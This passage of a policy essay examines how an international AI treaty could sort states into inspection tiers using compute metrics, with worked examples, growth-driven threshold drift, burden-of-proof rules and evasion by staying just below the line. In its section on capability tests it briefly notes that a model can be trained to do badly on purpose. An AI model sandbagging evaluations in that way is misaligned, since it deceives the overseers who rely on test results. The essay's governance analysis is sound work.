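| Largest run (FLOP) | 3.7 × 10^27 | none | 10^23 | 9.2 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 | A, D |

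A and D belong in the upper tier because they develop frontier models, and C belongs in the lower one. B's placement is debatable. It has no frontier developers, but inspectors need its consent to enter the campus, so it should be in the upper tier with duties limited to that site.

On that view, the chip count and power capacity each misplace two states, putting C in the upper tier and leaving D out of it. Total speed and the largest cluster misplace only D. The largest run puts D in the correct tier if D declares the run, but leaves B's campus without inspectors.

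If rented chips counted toward the user's state as well as the host's, D's total speed would rise to 320,000 H100e. Total speed and largest cluster would then both place all four states correctly. Chip count would still misplace D, because 300,000 H100e is only 120,000 B300s. D's power capacity would rise to 273 MW, which is too close to the boundary to place D reliably when estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.4.

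Total speed works well here partly because of the numbers chosen. With 2 million H20s instead of 1 million, C would have 300,000 H100e and would be in the upper tier even if all its chips were used to answer customers' questions.

### Rules for combining metrics

A treaty could instead combine several metrics in a weighted index. For example, the treaty body could divide each metric by its boundary, average the five results and place a state in the upper tier if the average is at least 1. Using the figures in the table, A scores about 20, B 3.4, C 1.4 and D 0.3, so the index misclassifies C and D, just as the chip count does. C enters the upper tier because its many slow chips and high power use offset its low computing speed, and D stays in the lower tier because its large run isn't enough to offset its lack of hardware.

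Different weights would not fix this if the four hardware metrics are weighted equally. D reaches a score of 1 only if the training run gets at least 82% of the weight, but B falls below 1 once the run gets more than 77%. Negotiators would also argue over the weights, since each government could calculate which ones favored it.

Under another rule, a state goes into the highest tier that any metric triggers. This puts all four states in the upper tier, so it misses none of them but needlessly subjects C to close inspection. Each added metric also raises the chance of placing a state too high by mistake. If each of five metrics had a 10% chance of wrongly putting a state above the line, and the errors were independent, the state would have a 41% chance of wrongly landing in the upper tier. The real figure would be lower because several metrics share the same chip records.

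The opposite rule, which requires every metric to exceed its boundary, would place only A in the upper tier. Lawmakers have used milder versions for companies. The revoked US order of 2023 applied its limit of 10^20 FLOP/s only to clusters whose networks also exceeded 100 gigabits per second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Requiring both conditions spares small developers, but a state could avoid the upper tier by staying below the boundary on a single metric.

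The metrics can also be used in sequence, each for the job it does best:

1. The treaty body screens states from outside. It multiplies a state's data-center power by the best efficiency then available and looks for unusually large sites. If the result is well below the boundary, the state stays in the lower tier.
2. States that don't pass the screen provide chip records by model and site. The treaty body places them by total computing speed, including chips that their companies rent abroad.
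3. A declared or suspected large training run moves a state up, whatever its hardware total. The absence of a declared run never moves a state down.

In the example, A and B go into the upper tier at the second step. C's 600 MW could support about 714,000 H100e if its chips were as efficient as B300s, so C has to open its records. The records show 150,000 H100e, so C stays in the lower tier. D's 21 MW could support only 25,000 H100e, so D passes the screen. Inspectors on B's campus discover D's rented chips when they learn the tenants' names, and D then moves to the upper tier because of its training run.

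| Rule | False alarms | Missed states |
|---|---|---|
| Total speed, by location only | none | D |
| Index with equal weights | C | D |
| Highest tier that any metric triggers | C | none, if D's run is known |
| All metrics above their boundaries | none | B and D |
| Sequence | none, but C must open its records | none, if D's run or rental is known |

The sequence requires some paperwork and perhaps a few visits from C, which is much less of a burden than permanent monitoring. Its main weakness is that D was discovered through B. If D's developer had spread its rentals over several lower-tier states, no inspectors would have seen the tenant lists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing rules came without an independent technical way to check reported training compute or confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Until such a method exists, the last step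 depends heavily on cloud companies, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The screen can fail too. A 10 MW site, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could hold B300s totaling 12,000 H100e, so a state would need about 21 undetected sites to reach the example's boundary of 250,000 H100e. Missing that many by oversight is unlikely, but deliberate concealment is harder to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips worldwide are unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Their figures are really in H100-equivalents, so that bound is about four times the boundary.

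### How fast a fixed boundary goes out of date

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. A state that starts at a tenth of a fixed boundary and grows at that rate will reach it after:

log(10) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 1.9 years

A state with 25,000 H100e would have 82,500 after one year and 272,000 after two, which would put it above a boundary of 250,000. C would cross that boundary in about five months.

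Growth has slowed recently. At 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's latest figure, the crossing would take 2.4 years. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Individual states' totals also grow in jumps, since one new campus can multiply a small country's compute within months.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined its draft treaty taking effect one to two years after publication, and even two years is short for a treaty. At 3.3-fold annual growth, national compute totals would rise between 3- and 11-fold in that time. If negotiators chose a tier boundary at the start, it could be badly out of date when the treaty took effect.

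### Fixed and relative boundaries

A relative boundary avoids this by moving with the leader. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared fixed and relative boundaries for AI models. They projected the total compute available for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year, and divided the share used for training among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They then counted the models above fixed thresholds and those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

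Their fixed-threshold results are running totals, but their relative results each cover a single year, so the first row below gives the yearly increases in their median totals.

| New models each year (median forecast) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The relative threshold gives regulators a steadier workload, although its 90% intervals are wide, from 6 to 35 models a year. Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and all the observed counts fell within its intervals. This is a weak test because they had also fitted the method to data from those years. The forecast is also for the number of models, while a treaty would sort states, which are far fewer.

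A relative boundary has a serious drawback for states, because a state could get less scrutiny while becoming able to train better models. In the example, 250,000 H100e is 2.5% of A's total. If A's total grew 3.3-fold in a year, a boundary of 2.5% would rise to 825,000 H100e, and D would drop into the lower tier with the same 320,000 H100e. But if algorithms became three times as efficient over that year, D's hardware could do what had previously taken 960,000 H100e. The boundary would also depend on an uncertain estimate of the leader's hardware, and the leader could release other states from inspection by building more.

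A tier's compute threshold needs to rise over time if the treaty is meant to monitor the leading states, and to fall if it is meant to forbid a fixed level of capability. Belfield wants his threshold for domestic regulation to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that thresholds have to fall as algorithms improve. Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier.

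A third approach adjusts the boundary for algorithmic progress, the way prices are adjusted for inflation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses this idea, called effective compute, but finds no agreed way to calculate it. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much to settle a dispute between governments.

Someone will therefore have to revise the number. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to change thresholds quickly, and cite the European Commission's power to do so without a new law. They concede that this leaves open how an expert panel would choose the new value. A treaty could fix the boundary for a year at a time and set a default change that applies if the panel can't agree. Without a default, any panel member that preferred the old number could keep it by blocking a decision.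 A fixed review date would also help, since American agencies are more likely to review their rules when the law sets a clear interval.

The starting level should also reflect what inspectors can check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose low limits as a precaution because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, but it concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. A reader replied that if 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, were enough for superintelligence, no limit could be enforced in practice, so a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one.

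That argument limits how low a hardware boundary can usefully go, but the boundary for training runs can be lower. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a safety buffer because later improvements to a finished model can be worth 5 to 30 times its training compute. With that buffer, the training run needed to move a state up a tier in the example would fall from 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP to between 2.6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

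### Entering and leaving a tier

A state near the boundary could switch tiers every year because of measurement error alone. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the highest plausible estimate for a state whose compute hasn't changed is about twice the lowest. The treaty could therefore move a state up a tier at 250,000 H100e but move it back down only when its estimate falls below 125,000, perhaps for two annual measurements in a row.

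This makes the tiers less fair. C, with 150,000 H100e, would stay in whichever tier it was already in, so two states with identical hardware could have different duties. That difference seems worth accepting because inspectors can't install and remove monitoring equipment every year. In a growing market, few states would drop back below the threshold anyway.

States that move to a higher tier will ask for a grace period, because governments have to admit inspectors and companies need time to protect trade secrets. But 250,000 H100e could complete 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours and 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, so a 90-day grace period would be long enough for a frontier run. The treaty could start reporting duties at once, allow 90 days to prepare for resident inspectors, and forbid large runs until the inspectors arrive.

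An early-warning level would make this easier. If states had to notify the treaty body when they reached half the boundary, a state whose compute grew 3.3-fold a year would give about seven months' notice. A signed contract for a large new campus should also trigger the notice.

### Who bears the doubt

Some estimates will be too uncertain to place a state clearly in one tier. Suppose a state's only AI hardware were at Huawei's Horinger campus, whose 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, and the tier boundary were 100,000. The central estimate of 81,000 would put the state in the lower tier, but a rough fit to the interval gives about a 30% chance that the true figure is above the boundary.

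Close inspection is justified if the expected harm of missing the state is greater than the expected cost of inspecting it needlessly:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Here *p* is the probability that the state is above the boundary. If *p* is 30%, the upper tier is the better choice when a miss is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a secret frontier project could cause a catastrophe will put the ratio far above 2.3, but a small state that expects foreign inspectors to expose its military secrets will not.

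The state can also reduce the uncertainty more easily than outsiders can. It can open its purchase records and buildings to inspection, while they can only buy more satellite images. This is a reason to base a state's tier on the upper end of the range unless it supplies better evidence. The EU's presumption of systemic risk works similarly.

The outside estimate for C is 714,000 H100e. C could respond with records showing a million H20s and let inspectors visit ten of its 50 sites, chosen at random. At the same power use, C's total would exceed 250,000 H100e only if at least nine sites had B300s instead of H20s. If nine did, inspectors would have an 89% chance of visiting at least one of them. C could settle the dispute this way in a few weeks without accepting permanent monitoring.

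The duty to rebut needs limits, because no state can prove that it has no other chips anywhere. The treaty body should have to identify a site, shipment or training run, publish its calculation and give a deadline. The state would have to answer only that claim. If the evidence comes from a rival's intelligence agency, a small panel could examine it in confidence. Otherwise the state would have to rebut something it couldn't see, and governments could use vague accusations to get inspectors into a competitor's laboratories.

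A refusal to answer should count against the state. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers could presume a substantive violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. A tier system could respond more mildly by placing the state according to the upper end of the estimate. Short deadlines matter because, at 3.3-fold annual growth, a year-long dispute would end with a ruling on a figure less than a third of the current one.

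### Bunching below the line

A sharp boundary gives states a reason to stop just short of it. A state with 240,000 H100e could train nearly as large a model as one with 250,000, but would avoid resident inspectors. If it stopped there, the treaty would at least have slowed its growth. The harm comes when its compute keeps growing in forms the metric doesn't cover. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* expects some companies to find "creative ways" to account for compute, and some data centers to move to places with lighter rules.

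Statistics won't help much in detecting evasion, because only a handful of states would be near the tier threshold at any time. If a state's total stayed at 240,000 H100e while the world's total tripled, that would justify questions but wouldn't prove evasion, because the state might have run out of money or electricity.

More, smaller steps would weaken the incentive. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US proposal, would have required registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and permit for those trained with more. A treaty could likewise require chip records from states at or above half the boundary and let inspectors visit a random sample of sites, with more visits as a state's total rose. Crossing the boundary would then add fewer duties at once, and the treaty body would already have records for the states most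 likely to cross it. However, states that will never train a frontier model would have more paperwork.

### The objection that only capability should count

A more basic objection is that no compute metric should assign a state to a tier without a direct test of what its models can do. Compute is a proxy for capability, so even a precise measurement of it can put a state in the wrong tier. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations doesn't show that a treaty rule achieved its purpose.

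Direct tests also have problems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no standard method for evaluating capabilities, and notes that results can change with the wording of a question or if the training data contains test material. Evaluators need much more access to test capabilities than to check compute, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. It is also far easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject evaluations as the main threshold because no set of tests covers every risk.

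Tests also share two weaknesses with the largest training run as a metric. The results come only after the model exists, and a state can keep a model secret.

Tests are still useful for moving states up. If D's developer released a model that matched the best in the world, the treaty body would have a reason to ask for training records even if nobody had found the rental. But a poor test result should not move any state down, for the same reason that an empty list of declared runs should not.
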